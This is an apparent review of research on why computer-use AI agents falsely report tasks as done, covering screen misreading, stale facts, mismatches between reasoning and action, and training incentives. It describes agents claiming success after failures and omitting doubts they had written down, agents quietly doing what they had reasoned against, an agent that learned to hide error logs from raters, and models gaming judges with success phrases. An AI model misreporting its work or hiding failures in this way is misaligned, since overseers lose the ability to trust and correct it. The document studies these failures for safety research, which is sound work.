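In one test, a model saw the screen just before and after a single action and had to name the action. The best models recognised clicks and typed text well, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.95. They did worse on drags (about 0.75), scrolls (0.70) and key commands such as Ctrl+S (0.66). No model named the exact keys in more than 46.4% of cases.

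Key commands are hard to recognise partly because they may change little on the screen. For Pillai and colleagues, the computer's state includes what is on display, hidden details such as keyboard focus, the saved files, the running programs and the context of the task. Two different states can produce almost the same screenshot. A saved document and an unsaved one, for example, may differ by a single character in the title bar. An agent that fails to press "Save", as Sonnet 4.5 often did in the A11y-CUA recordings, may therefore find no sign of the mistake when it checks the screen afterwards.

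In the other test, the models had to put three screenshots in chronological order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot came from a different recording, much as an agent might have the wrong file open. The models weren't told which sets these were, so a random guess would be right 8.3% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ordered 65.1% of the ordinary sets correctly.

Claude Opus 4.8 found the stray screenshot in 97.1% of the mixed sets, but it got the whole answer right in only 51.4%. When it found the stray screenshot, it put the other two in the right order about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

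A working agent has an easier job than the test in some ways, since it knows which action it sent and in what order its screenshots arrived. But it also has to handle cases where the effect of an action is unclear, and human reviewers removed those pairs from the test. The test therefore shows that models have trouble reading changes on a screen, but not how often this leads to a false report. The office tasks from Artificial Analysis give a better idea of that, because agents lost many of their points by misreading and still reported the work as done.

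### Relying on something that is no longer true

An agent can also read a screen correctly and draw a conclusion that later stops being true. The developer who ran the 160 browser tests recorded a clear case with another model, Llama-3.3-70B. The agent had to log in to a practice website, which shows a "Login" link to visitors and a "Logout" link to people who have logged in. The run went as follows:

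1. The agent typed the username.
2. It typed the password.
3. It clicked the login button, and the site logged it in.
4. It noted, correctly, that the "Logout" link indicated a successful login. Then it clicked that link, and the site logged it out.
5. It reported: "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

The agent correctly concluded that it was logged in, but its own next click made that false. It kept the conclusion and cited the new page as evidence, although that page showed that it was logged out. A bare "Done" would have hidden the mistake. Someone who heard the agent's full sentence might have caught it, because a site doesn't usually offer a "Login" link to someone already logged in.

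The model failed in 34 of 89 runs of this task. In ordinary conditions, every successful run ended after the third step and every failed run included the extra click. When the developer placed three harmless links ahead of "Logout", none of 26 further runs failed, apparently because the extra click no longer landed on "Logout", but the agent still hadn't recognised that it was finished. On the same page, Mistral Small made almost the same remark about the "Logout" link and then stopped. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why only one of them stopped.

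In that run the agent itself changed the page, but pages also change on their own. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace in which a fact changes after the agent has read it. In one task, the agent looked up where a vaccination session would take place. When it started to book an appointment, the software moved the session to another clinic without announcing it. The original page was still available and showed the new location.

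Claude Opus 5 did each of 16 bookings under three conditions:

| What the agent saw before confirming | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the original page | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

The reminder helped little because the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs. The contrast was even larger in an earlier round, where Opus 5 booked the right clinic in 10 of 10 runs with the current location on the review page and in 0 of 10 without it. Kadu and colleagues treat that round only as a source of hypotheses because it ran under an earlier version of their rules. In that round and two similar ones with other Claude models, the agent never reopened the original page after the change in the 24 runs without the extra information, and no report mentioned that the session had moved.

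Agents sometimes catch such changes. In a second task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim up to a limit that changed partway through. Opus 5 reopened the policy record in all ten runs and approved the right amount each time. Claude Sonnet 5 reopened it in one run and approved the right amount in one. When the approval page showed the current policy, Sonnet 5 succeeded in nine. The instructions asked for the limit "as it stands when you approve", which may have prompted Opus 5 to check, whereas the clinic task contained no such hint. The samples are small, and after a correction for the number of tests in the paper, Sonnet 5's improvement was no longer statistically significant, though the benefit of showing the clinic's current location still was.

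An agent that acts on outdated information can still report its actions accurately. Sonnet 5 approved an outdated amount in nine runs, and Kadu and colleagues' scoring implies that its report stated that amount correctly in at least eight of them. A supervisor who compared those reports with the action log would find no discrepancy, and would need to check the current policy to see the mistake.

The set-up may have made the problem worse, because at each step the model received the current page, a list of its past actions and its own short notes, but no earlier pages. A longer memory would not have solved the problem, though, because it would have kept the old location without supplying the new one.

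### Reasoning one thing and doing another

Agents usually write out their reasoning before each action, but the action doesn't always match it. An agent might reason that it should select Friday, but then tap Saturday. If it bases its report on its reasoning and not on the calendar, it will tell the traveller that it chose Friday.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, studied such mismatches in phone agents. At each step $n$ of a task, their datasets list a correct action $a_n^*$. The agent writes its reasoning $c_n$ and takes an action $a_n$. A separate model then infers $f(c_n)$, the action that the reasoning implies. Over $N$ steps, the **execution gap** is the share in which the reasoning is right but the action is wrong:

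$$\mathrm{EG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(c_n) = a_n^* \text{ and } a_n \neq a_n^*\}$$

The **reasoning gap** is the share in which the action is right but the reasoning is wrong:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(c_n) \neq a_n^* \text{ and } a_n = a_n^*\}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps. Both its reasoning and its action are right in 80, only the reasoning is right in 9, only the action is right in 3, and both are wrong in 8. The execution gap is 9% and the reasoning gap is 3%. The reasoning is right in 89 steps and the action in 83, and this difference of 6 percentage points is also the difference between the two gaps.

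Dong and colleagues tested three openly available phone agents on three datasets. Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps, meaning the agents reasoned correctly more often than they acted correctly. Larger models had smaller gaps overall, but even the largest had sizable execution gaps. A report drawn from these agents' reasoning would therefore tend to make the work sound better than it was. This is an inference, because the study did not examine closing reports.

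The two gaps also omit mismatches in which the reasoning and the action are both wrong. If the agent reasons that it should select Saturday but taps Sunday when the right answer was Friday, the step counts only as "both wrong". The gaps may also include mismatches that didn't occur, because the model that interprets the reasoning sees the screenshot too and may work out the right action from reasoning too vague to imply one. Its verdicts usually matched human labels, but the comparison left out cases where the human labellers disagreed or couldn't decide.

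Kumar and colleagues measured a similar mismatch on the desktop. Their "say-do gap" is the number of steps in which the agent announces a change of course, such as a "different approach", but then repeats one of its previous three actions. This gap and two related signals barely improved a prediction of failure based on the length of the run, so such mismatches may be real but not useful as a warning.

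*Just Do It!?* calls this kind of mismatch a "thought–action disconnect", in which the agent's actions diverge from its reasoning. The paper introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks in which the agent needs to consider the context, deal with an ambiguity, or recognise that the request is contradictory or impossible. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, pursued the goal regardless in an average of 80.8% of cases. That figure covers every form of blind persistence, not just the disconnect. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

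### Reporting an attempt as a result

An agent that clicks "Reserve" without looking at the next screen can only report what it attempted or intended. This might also explain why some reports seem to shift towards describing the plan.

The system that Kumar and colleagues built did not require the agent to check its work. When the agent declared a task done, the software recorded a success without verifying it. The agent sometimes checked anyway. In one run, it had to brighten a picture on a slide, and it measured the change in brightness before claiming to have finished.

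Checking that each step worked may still not be enough. In a document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan relied on wrong assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 when the researchers gave it the right content. On the first attempt, "done" meant that the agent had finished its plan, even though it had not completed the user's task.

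*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a system in which a separate model compares screenshots from before and after each action and describes what changed. That model is instructed never to assume that an action succeeded without clear evidence in the screenshots. This separates the description of the work from the agent's intentions, although the second model can still misread the screen.

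The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others because the cause is hard to distinguish from misreading. An agent that reports a booking while the page is still loading may have mistaken the page for a confirmation, or it may have ignored the page. A researcher could test for misreading by asking the agent to describe its last screen. If it correctly describes a loading page and still reports a booking, misreading is not the explanation.

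### Does the agent know that its report is wrong?

An agent sometimes notes signs of trouble in its written reasoning but leaves them out of its report. In one run, Kumar and colleagues' agent wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." In another, it suspected that it was "toggling the same checkboxes repeatedly". The agent claimed success at the end of both runs, and both scored zero.

Kumar and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for phrases that signal difficulty, such as "not working" and "different approach". These phrases appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. Only 12 failed runs had no such phrase, so at least 52 of the 64 false success claims followed one. The agent mentioned an obstacle in only three of the 64 claims, so in at least 49 it left out difficulties it had written about earlier.

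A listener could have learned much more from the agent's remarks expressing doubt than from its claim of success. Runs with such a remark failed 31% of the time, compared with 7% for runs without one. Part of the difference arises because failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which gave the agent more chances to express doubt.

These remarks don't show that the agent knew it had failed. Of the 190 runs that contained such a remark, 131 succeeded, so the agent often ran into trouble and then recovered. In a failed run, it may have wrongly believed it had recovered. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words, a rough measure of its confidence, didn't help predict failure once run length was taken into account. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, but they didn't study whether an agent might try to evade oversight, so they can't rule that out.

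The clearest conflict between the agent's reasoning and its report in that study is still in the four tasks that it recognised as impossible but reported as done because it deferred to the feasibility gate.

False claims in OverclaimBench's file reviews are harder to explain, because an agent that worked without subagents had made every call to open a file itself. One innocent explanation is that agents round "almost all" up to "all". If so, false claims should be more common among agents that had nearly finished, but Smyth and colleagues did not find this. Rounding up therefore can't be the whole explanation, but an agent could still make the same false claim unknowingly if it never compared its calls with the list of files.

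Agents seem to deliberately conceal what they did in a small share of real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 coding sessions, describes agents that reasoned they shouldn't do something and then quietly did it.

### Telling error, carelessness and deceit apart

Nobody can observe an agent's intentions directly, but error, carelessness and deceit should leave different evidence and respond to different changes:

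| Explanation | What the agent had to go on | What should make the report more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Everything it had seen seemed to support the claim | Showing it the correct information |
| Carelessness | Contrary evidence was in its records or easy to reach, but it didn't use it | Making it check before it reports |
| Deceit | Its reasoning, or its answers to other questions, treated the claim as false | Removing what it gains from the false claim, or making a check likely |

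By this standard, the clinic bookings the agent made without any extra information look like errors, since nothing suggested that the session had moved. When it received a reminder and a link but didn't follow the link, carelessness is a better description, although following it would have used some of the agent's 48 permitted actions. Deceit is unlikely because the agent nearly always booked the right clinic once it saw the current location.

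The login run doesn't look like deceit either. In its report, the agent quoted the "Login" link on the screen, which was evidence against its own claim. An agent trying to hide a failure would have had no reason to mention the link.

In the file reviews, the agent's tool calls contradicted its claim, which suggests carelessness at least. To test for more than carelessness, a researcher could copy a finished run and replace the request for a report with a neutral question, such as "Which files did you open?" If the agent listed the files correctly in the copy but claimed a complete review in the original, it had the information and still made a false claim. This would be stronger evidence than a remark made halfway through the work.

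Evidence that an agent could have recalled what it did still wouldn't establish deceit, because the agent might write its reports out of habit, without using what it could recall. Training that rewards successful-sounding reports could create such a habit. A researcher would also want to know whether false claims became more common when the agent had something to gain. DecepEval found higher rates of deception under pressure, which fits that pattern, but an agent could also read a warning about its score as an instruction to present the work favourably.

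An agent's written reasoning can't by itself settle why its report differs from what it did. The reasoning gap includes steps in which an agent took the right action after reasoning that pointed to a different one, so the written reasoning doesn't always determine the action. Reasoning with no sign of deceit may still accompany a claim the agent could have recognised as false, and a suspicious remark may have had no influence on the report.

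A person on the phone can't run these tests. Asking the agent to check again may correct a careless report. But in the clinic task, a second look at the booking would have confirmed the location the agent had chosen without revealing that the session had moved.

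## Does training reward misleading reports, and can it reward honest ones?

Whether an agent habitually reports success depends on what its training rewards. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers or runs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the model in training learns to produce what the second model scores highly. Raters can reward only what they can see, so if they see just the closing message, an agent that booked the wrong Friday and says "Done, it's booked" gets the same score as one that booked the right Friday and says the same. It probably scores higher than an agent that admits the mistake.

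Smyth and colleagues cite 2026 research suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what graders appear to reward, sometimes making them less honest. The theory behind this predates that research and is fairly simple.

### What looks good to the rater

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches when the rater sees only part of a run. During the run, the computer passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}$, which has some value to the person, $G(\vec{s})$. The rater sees only $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log file. From this the rater forms a belief $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))$, the probability that some sequence $\vec{s}\,'$ is what really happened. The run therefore appears to be worth

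$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))\; G(\vec{s}\,')$$

A rater comparing two runs is more likely to choose the one that appears more valuable. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns the apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the true value $G$. Training therefore pushes the agent's policy $\pi$, its way of choosing actions, toward a high average apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, while the person wants a high average true value $J(\pi)$.

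In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The driver always installs and is worth 1 to the person. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure never reaches the log, which is all the rater reads. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more.

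Suppose installing CUDA works half the time. If the driver appears in the log but CUDA doesn't, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried, and gives each explanation a 50% probability.

| After the driver is installed | True value | What the log shows about CUDA | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | A success message | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error is logged | −4 | An error | −4 |
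| CUDA fails and the error is hidden | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| The agent doesn't try | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

The apparent value of −2 is the average of −5 and 1. An agent that logs its errors has a true average of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3.5$, and its apparent average is the same. An agent that hides them has a true average of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 3.0$, but an apparent average of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$. Training therefore favours the agent that hides its errors, even though its true average is lower. When Lang and colleagues ran the training with these numbers and a simulated rater, the agent learned to hide its errors.

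This rater already suspects a hidden failure half the time, but hiding failures still benefits the agent until that suspicion rises above 5/6, or about 83%. An agent trained on a traveller's ratings would gain by mentioning that the card was declined only if the traveller were that suspicious of every report that didn't mention the card.

### The theorem

Lang and colleagues separate two ways in which a rater can be wrong about a run. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the run appears better than it is, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it appears worse:

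$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}))$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over the runs that a policy produces. Compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a policy $\pi$ shows

- **deceptive inflation** if the rater overestimates it more and it looks better: $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$;
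- **overjustification** if the rater underestimates it less but it does worse: $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

If each state always produces the same observation, then a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy $\pi^*$ that is best but doesn't look best.

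This follows from the definitions. For every policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

$\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ looks better to the rater than $\pi^*$ but is worse, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. This means the rater overestimates $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ more than $\pi^*$, underestimates it less, or both.

Making the rater more suspicious isn't a complete remedy, because it can lead to overjustification. Suppose CUDA has a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would value that run at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so the agent learns to make the attempt and log it even though stopping would be better. In this example, whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one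 in three, no level of suspicion leads training to the right policy. An agent that reads out forty clicks to prove it did nothing wrong has a milder form of the same fault if the listener would rather have saved the time.

The theorem doesn't predict how often agents will mislead people, because it applies only where the policy that looks best to raters differs from the one that is best. It also assumes that raters form beliefs about everything that could have happened and compare expected values, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the computer, which a real computer-use agent doesn't. It therefore covers reports that training has shaped to look good to the rater, but not reports that are wrong because the agent misread a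 screen.

Lang and colleagues also don't analyse the case closest to eyes-off supervision, in which the agent itself tells the rater what it did. In their model, the agent influences the rater only through the state of the computer. They mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures the owner that the assets are growing, but they don't analyse it. Their definitions would still work if the agent's message counted as part of the computer's state, as the log does. The incentive to mislead would be stronger, though, because an agent that writes the report can falsely state that CUDA is installed as well as remove an error.

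### When feedback can't settle the question

Developers could try to correct for what the rater couldn't see. If they knew the rater's beliefs exactly, they could work backwards from the choices to the values behind them. Lang and colleagues prove that this works only up to a point. A value function $\tilde{G}$ fits all the rater's choices exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

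The constant $c$ makes no difference here. $\mathbf{B}$ is the table of the rater's beliefs, and $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change in value that averages to zero under those beliefs, whatever the rater sees. $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of individual states over a run, so $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains the changes that some set of rewards could produce. If the two sets share anything except zero, even unlimited feedback leaves the rater's values ambiguous.

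The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, we can infer from the rater's choices only that their average value is 10. Both might be worth 10, but a rater who values the installation at 30 with errors suppressed and −10 without would make the same choices, and for that rater the agent should suppress errors. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, a method given the rater's beliefs still learned to hide errors in this 50–50 case. It found the best policy in three other cases, one of them by luck according to the paper.

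More information would help here, unlike more comparisons. A rater who could see the installation command would have no ambiguity to resolve. A rater who knew precisely how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, could give correct feedback on average without seeing anything. Raters could also ask the agent for information, but how much that helps depends on whether training can make its answers honest.

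### Training a reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still looked fine. To predict that video, the system must somehow represent the tampering. This knowledge is "latent" because it is in the model's internal calculations but not in the video.

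The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the right answers in situations simple enough for them to understand. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in situations they can't understand.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A **direct translator** puts the model's internal information about the diamond into words. A **human simulator** predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The training data can't distinguish them because they agree on every question that people can answer correctly, but they disagree when the video is misleading, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people mislabel some training examples, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

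A computer-use agent acts as the reporter when it writes its closing message. Suppose the agent reads on an early page that a city tax brings the hotel's price to 152 euros, but the last screenshot shows a confirmation for 140 euros. A rater who checks the report against that screenshot would accept "It's within your budget". A direct translator would tell the traveller about the tax, while a human simulator would repeat the rater's conclusion that the booking is within budget. Someone watching the screen might remember the tax from the earlier page, but the traveller sees only the report.

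A human simulator could still be useful. If raters in training had studied every screenshot, it would report what a careful observer would have believed, which would usually be right. A direct translator would still make some false reports, because it can pass on only the information the agent has. In the clinic bookings, the agent had received no sign that the session had moved.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews some of the many proposals for favouring the direct translator. One is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, because a human simulator says "yes" both when the diamond is there and when the camera falsely shows it, while a direct translator changes its answer. But a dishonest reporter can earn that reward without its answers being any more informative. It can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick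 one of the situations a person would consider possible, then answer as if that situation were real.

### What later work has settled

The main answer so far is negative. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable. If $Y$ is the fact in question and $x$ is what the agent has observed, an answer $y$ is honest when

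$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the agent's own beliefs. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable, so it generalises the human simulator to any kind of judge, including a judge model.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about agents that perform optimally by the standard of their training:

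- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The result for learnable mistakes is more worrying in practice, because the judges described earlier make systematic mistakes. If judge models treat long runs as evidence of success, an agent can learn to claim success after long runs.

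The result for perfect feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed if the training method doesn't favour some agents over others that perform equally well. Real training tends to find some solutions more easily than others, but nobody knows whether it finds honesty more easily than simulation. A developer could also use evidence from inside the model, not just its behaviour. The proof simplifies the problem by assuming that people and the agent divide the world into the same set of facts, which avoids a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues considered central.

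Another approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for objecting to a wrong answer was 1, and the reward for wrongly agreeing varied from 0.5 to 1.5. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a setting that hadn't appeared in training. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without information about the evaluator.

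However, three of the nine training runs failed to learn the distinction, even though the task made it easier to learn. In the lower half of the reward range, objecting earned more reward than agreeing, so the model could learn from experience that stricter evaluators reward honesty. Raters of a screen agent's reports may not know how much they are missing, so they couldn't label their feedback as accurately as it was labelled in this task.

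### Judges that reward success language

Developers increasingly use judge models in place of human raters, but a judge model can also reward what merely sounds successful. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model to simulate computers by predicting what a terminal, website or phone would show after a given action. A judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency.

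The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The team made three changes:

1. A program checked some predictions against a definite right answer, and this check supplied a tenth of the combined reward.
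2. The judge had to sort the content by type and require an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so praise in those places earned nothing.
3. The software passed only the prediction itself to the judge, which kept any self-praise in the model's reasoning from affecting the score.

The simulator's output wasn't a report to a user, so this case doesn't show that agents learn to overstate their work in the same way. But developers train agents on the simulator. If its simulated websites showed success too readily, an agent might learn to expect success after every click. This is speculation, but that expectation would affect what the agent believed as well as what it wrote.

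Yang and colleagues mention a similar case in which an assistant learned to append evaluations calling its own answers helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. But they also cite a test in which researchers submitted the same persuasive text in answer to every question, without any information about the task. That text won under 1% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model, though structured attacks on the judge did better. Confident language alone doesn't fool every judge, so the risk depends on the judge and on how long the model has had to learn its weaknesses during training.

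### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the work. After the model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, has answered the user, the developer's software asks for a second output, the confession. It contains

- every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed;
- an assessment of whether the answer followed each one;
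- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits it cheated keeps what it gained and also earns a reward for confessing. OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line", in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Someone who turned themselves in through a real tip line would not keep their gains and collect a reward as well. The researchers hypothesize that this setup produces honest confessions.

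In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length but labelled them "(12)" and "(18)". It admitted in the confession that it had not met the requirement, but the false labels stayed in the answer, so a user who heard only the letter would still have believed them.

The model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. The 4.4% figure excludes false confessions, in which the model admits to something it didn't do.

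OpenAI then trained the model with a weak judge model scoring both the main answers and the confessions. The weak judge's scores for the main answers rose while a stronger judge's scores fell, as Lang and colleagues' theory would predict. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply.

OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the judge. That is plausible when the judge can compare the confession with a letter and count the words. It is less plausible for a booking if the judge has no screenshots, because "I booked the room" is as easy to write as "I clicked the button but saw no confirmation". A confession is also a report to an evaluator, so a judge that sees too little can reward a misleading confession.

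Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This limits how much confessions could help someone who can't see the screen, since the strongest agents now lose many of their points by misreading. Confessions would help more when an agent has dropped a condition such as "under 150 euros", because the model has to list the condition and say whether it complied. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. A user would benefit only if the product requested the confession and read it out.

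### Candour or cheap admissions?

An agent that adds "I may have made a mistake" to every report is no more informative than one that always says "Done". Whether training produces such an agent depends on how it rewards each kind of report.

Suppose a correct admission of failure earns $a$, a correct success claim earns $c$, and a wrong report of either kind earns nothing. An agent that puts the chance of failure at $q$ earns more by admitting failure when

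$$q\,a > (1-q)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{a+c}$$

If correct reports of success and failure get equal rewards, the agent should admit failure only when it thinks failure is more likely than not. An agent that fails 20% of the time and can't tell which runs went wrong would get the most reward by always saying "Done". If the reward for correctly admitting failure were five times as large, the threshold would fall to about 17%, and the same agent would get the most reward by always admitting failure, although four in five runs had succeeded. In both cases the agent gives the same report after every run, so the listener can't use it to tell which runs failed.

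Training can reward honest reports by asking the agent for a probability and grading it with the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. The score penalises the squared difference between the stated probability $x$ and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. If the agent's actual estimate is $q$, its expected penalty is $q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2$. This is lowest when $x = q$, so the agent does best by stating $q$. Someone still has to find out what happened in the runs used for training.

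Experiments with small models show both failures. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short Python functions were correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward $b$, even if the function was buggy. Answering "buggy" earned $r$ only if the model gave an input on which the function failed. "Correct" resembles an agent's unchecked report of "Done", and "buggy" resembles an admission of failure backed by evidence.

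Suppose a model is rewarded $r$ for proving a bug with a valid failing input and $b$ for an unchecked claim that the code is correct. If it finds such an input with probability $p$, then on a buggy function honesty earns $pr$ on average and bluffing earns $b$. Training should therefore preserve honesty when $pr/b$ is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No training run above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, but many runs below 1 did. For one code model, $p$ was 0.735 before training, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

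A much larger reward than that caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, while at a ratio of 2 they did about as well as before training. The false alarms received no reward, because a correct function has no failing input. The models had learned to answer "buggy" on buggy programs, where that answer was highly rewarded, and generalised it to correct ones. Requiring evidence for an admission is therefore not enough to prevent unfounded admissions if the reward is too large.

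Checking evidence made a difference in one comparison on logic puzzles, where Bottman and Oblomkov set the ratio slightly below the threshold, at 0.95. In four runs, a checker rewarded only valid evidence. In four others, the software rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four checked runs recovered, ending with honest answers on 68–85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible, while all four random runs collapsed into bluffing. With the checker, the model could increase its reward by getting better at finding evidence.

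In one set of logic-puzzle runs that collapsed, a simple readout of the model's internal activity, fitted before training, could still recover the right answer. Training had changed what the model said but had not removed the right answer from its internal activity, much as Christiano and colleagues feared. This result also gives some hope for methods that look inside the model.

On this evidence, rewarding admissions for their own sake is likely to teach models to make uninformative ones, while rewarding accuracy can teach candour if something checks both admissions and success claims. The models were small and gave one-word verdicts on short problems. A long report about screen work gives an agent many more ways to sound candid, such as admitting a trivial fault while leaving out a serious one.

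### Rewards the agent can't write

To reward accurate reports, developers need a record that the agent can't alter. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes training environments in which software outside the agent's reach signs every command as it happens. A separate program then computes the reward from the signed record and the end state. It never uses the agent's transcript as evidence of what the agent did.

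In one task, the agent writes a small program and reports whether its tests passed. A correct program passes 16 of the 17 tests. The other test always fails because its data contradict the written rules. Even an agent that writes a correct program must therefore report a failure, and it earns the reward only if its report matches the last real test run. If it reports a result without running the tests, it earns nothing, even if the program is correct. Ghosh also wrote 22 scripted cheats for this task, such as faking the test results, and the grader had to reject all of them before release.

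This design blocks an unearned "passed", but an agent trained only on this task could learn to run the tests and write "failed" without reading the result, because the true answer for a correct program is always "failed". Developers would need to mix in tasks where all the tests pass. Ghosh's results show how finished Claude models behave in such environments, but not what training in them would produce.

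A developer could build the same kind of task for a booking agent, using a mock hotel site whose reservation system keeps its own log. The reward could depend on whether a reported booking exists and whether its date and price match the report. Ghosh's grader can use a rule to compare the report with the record because the agent has to state the test result on one line in a fixed format. The grader doesn't check the rest of the message. For a free-form claim such as "I compared six hotels and chose the quietest", the developer would again need a judge model, and the agent could learn what that judge accepts.

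## Can people find errors by reading an agent's account?

Many agents provide a trace, a running account of the plan, each action and the reasons for it, often with screenshots. Someone who doubts an agent's report can try to check it by reading the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people find errors this way. Each study had twelve participants, who all worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents. They used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that some of the researchers had helped build. It shows its written trace next to a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots.

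### What people missed in a full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so a wrong result means the agent made a mistake and the person didn't correct it.

| Task | Wrong results | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
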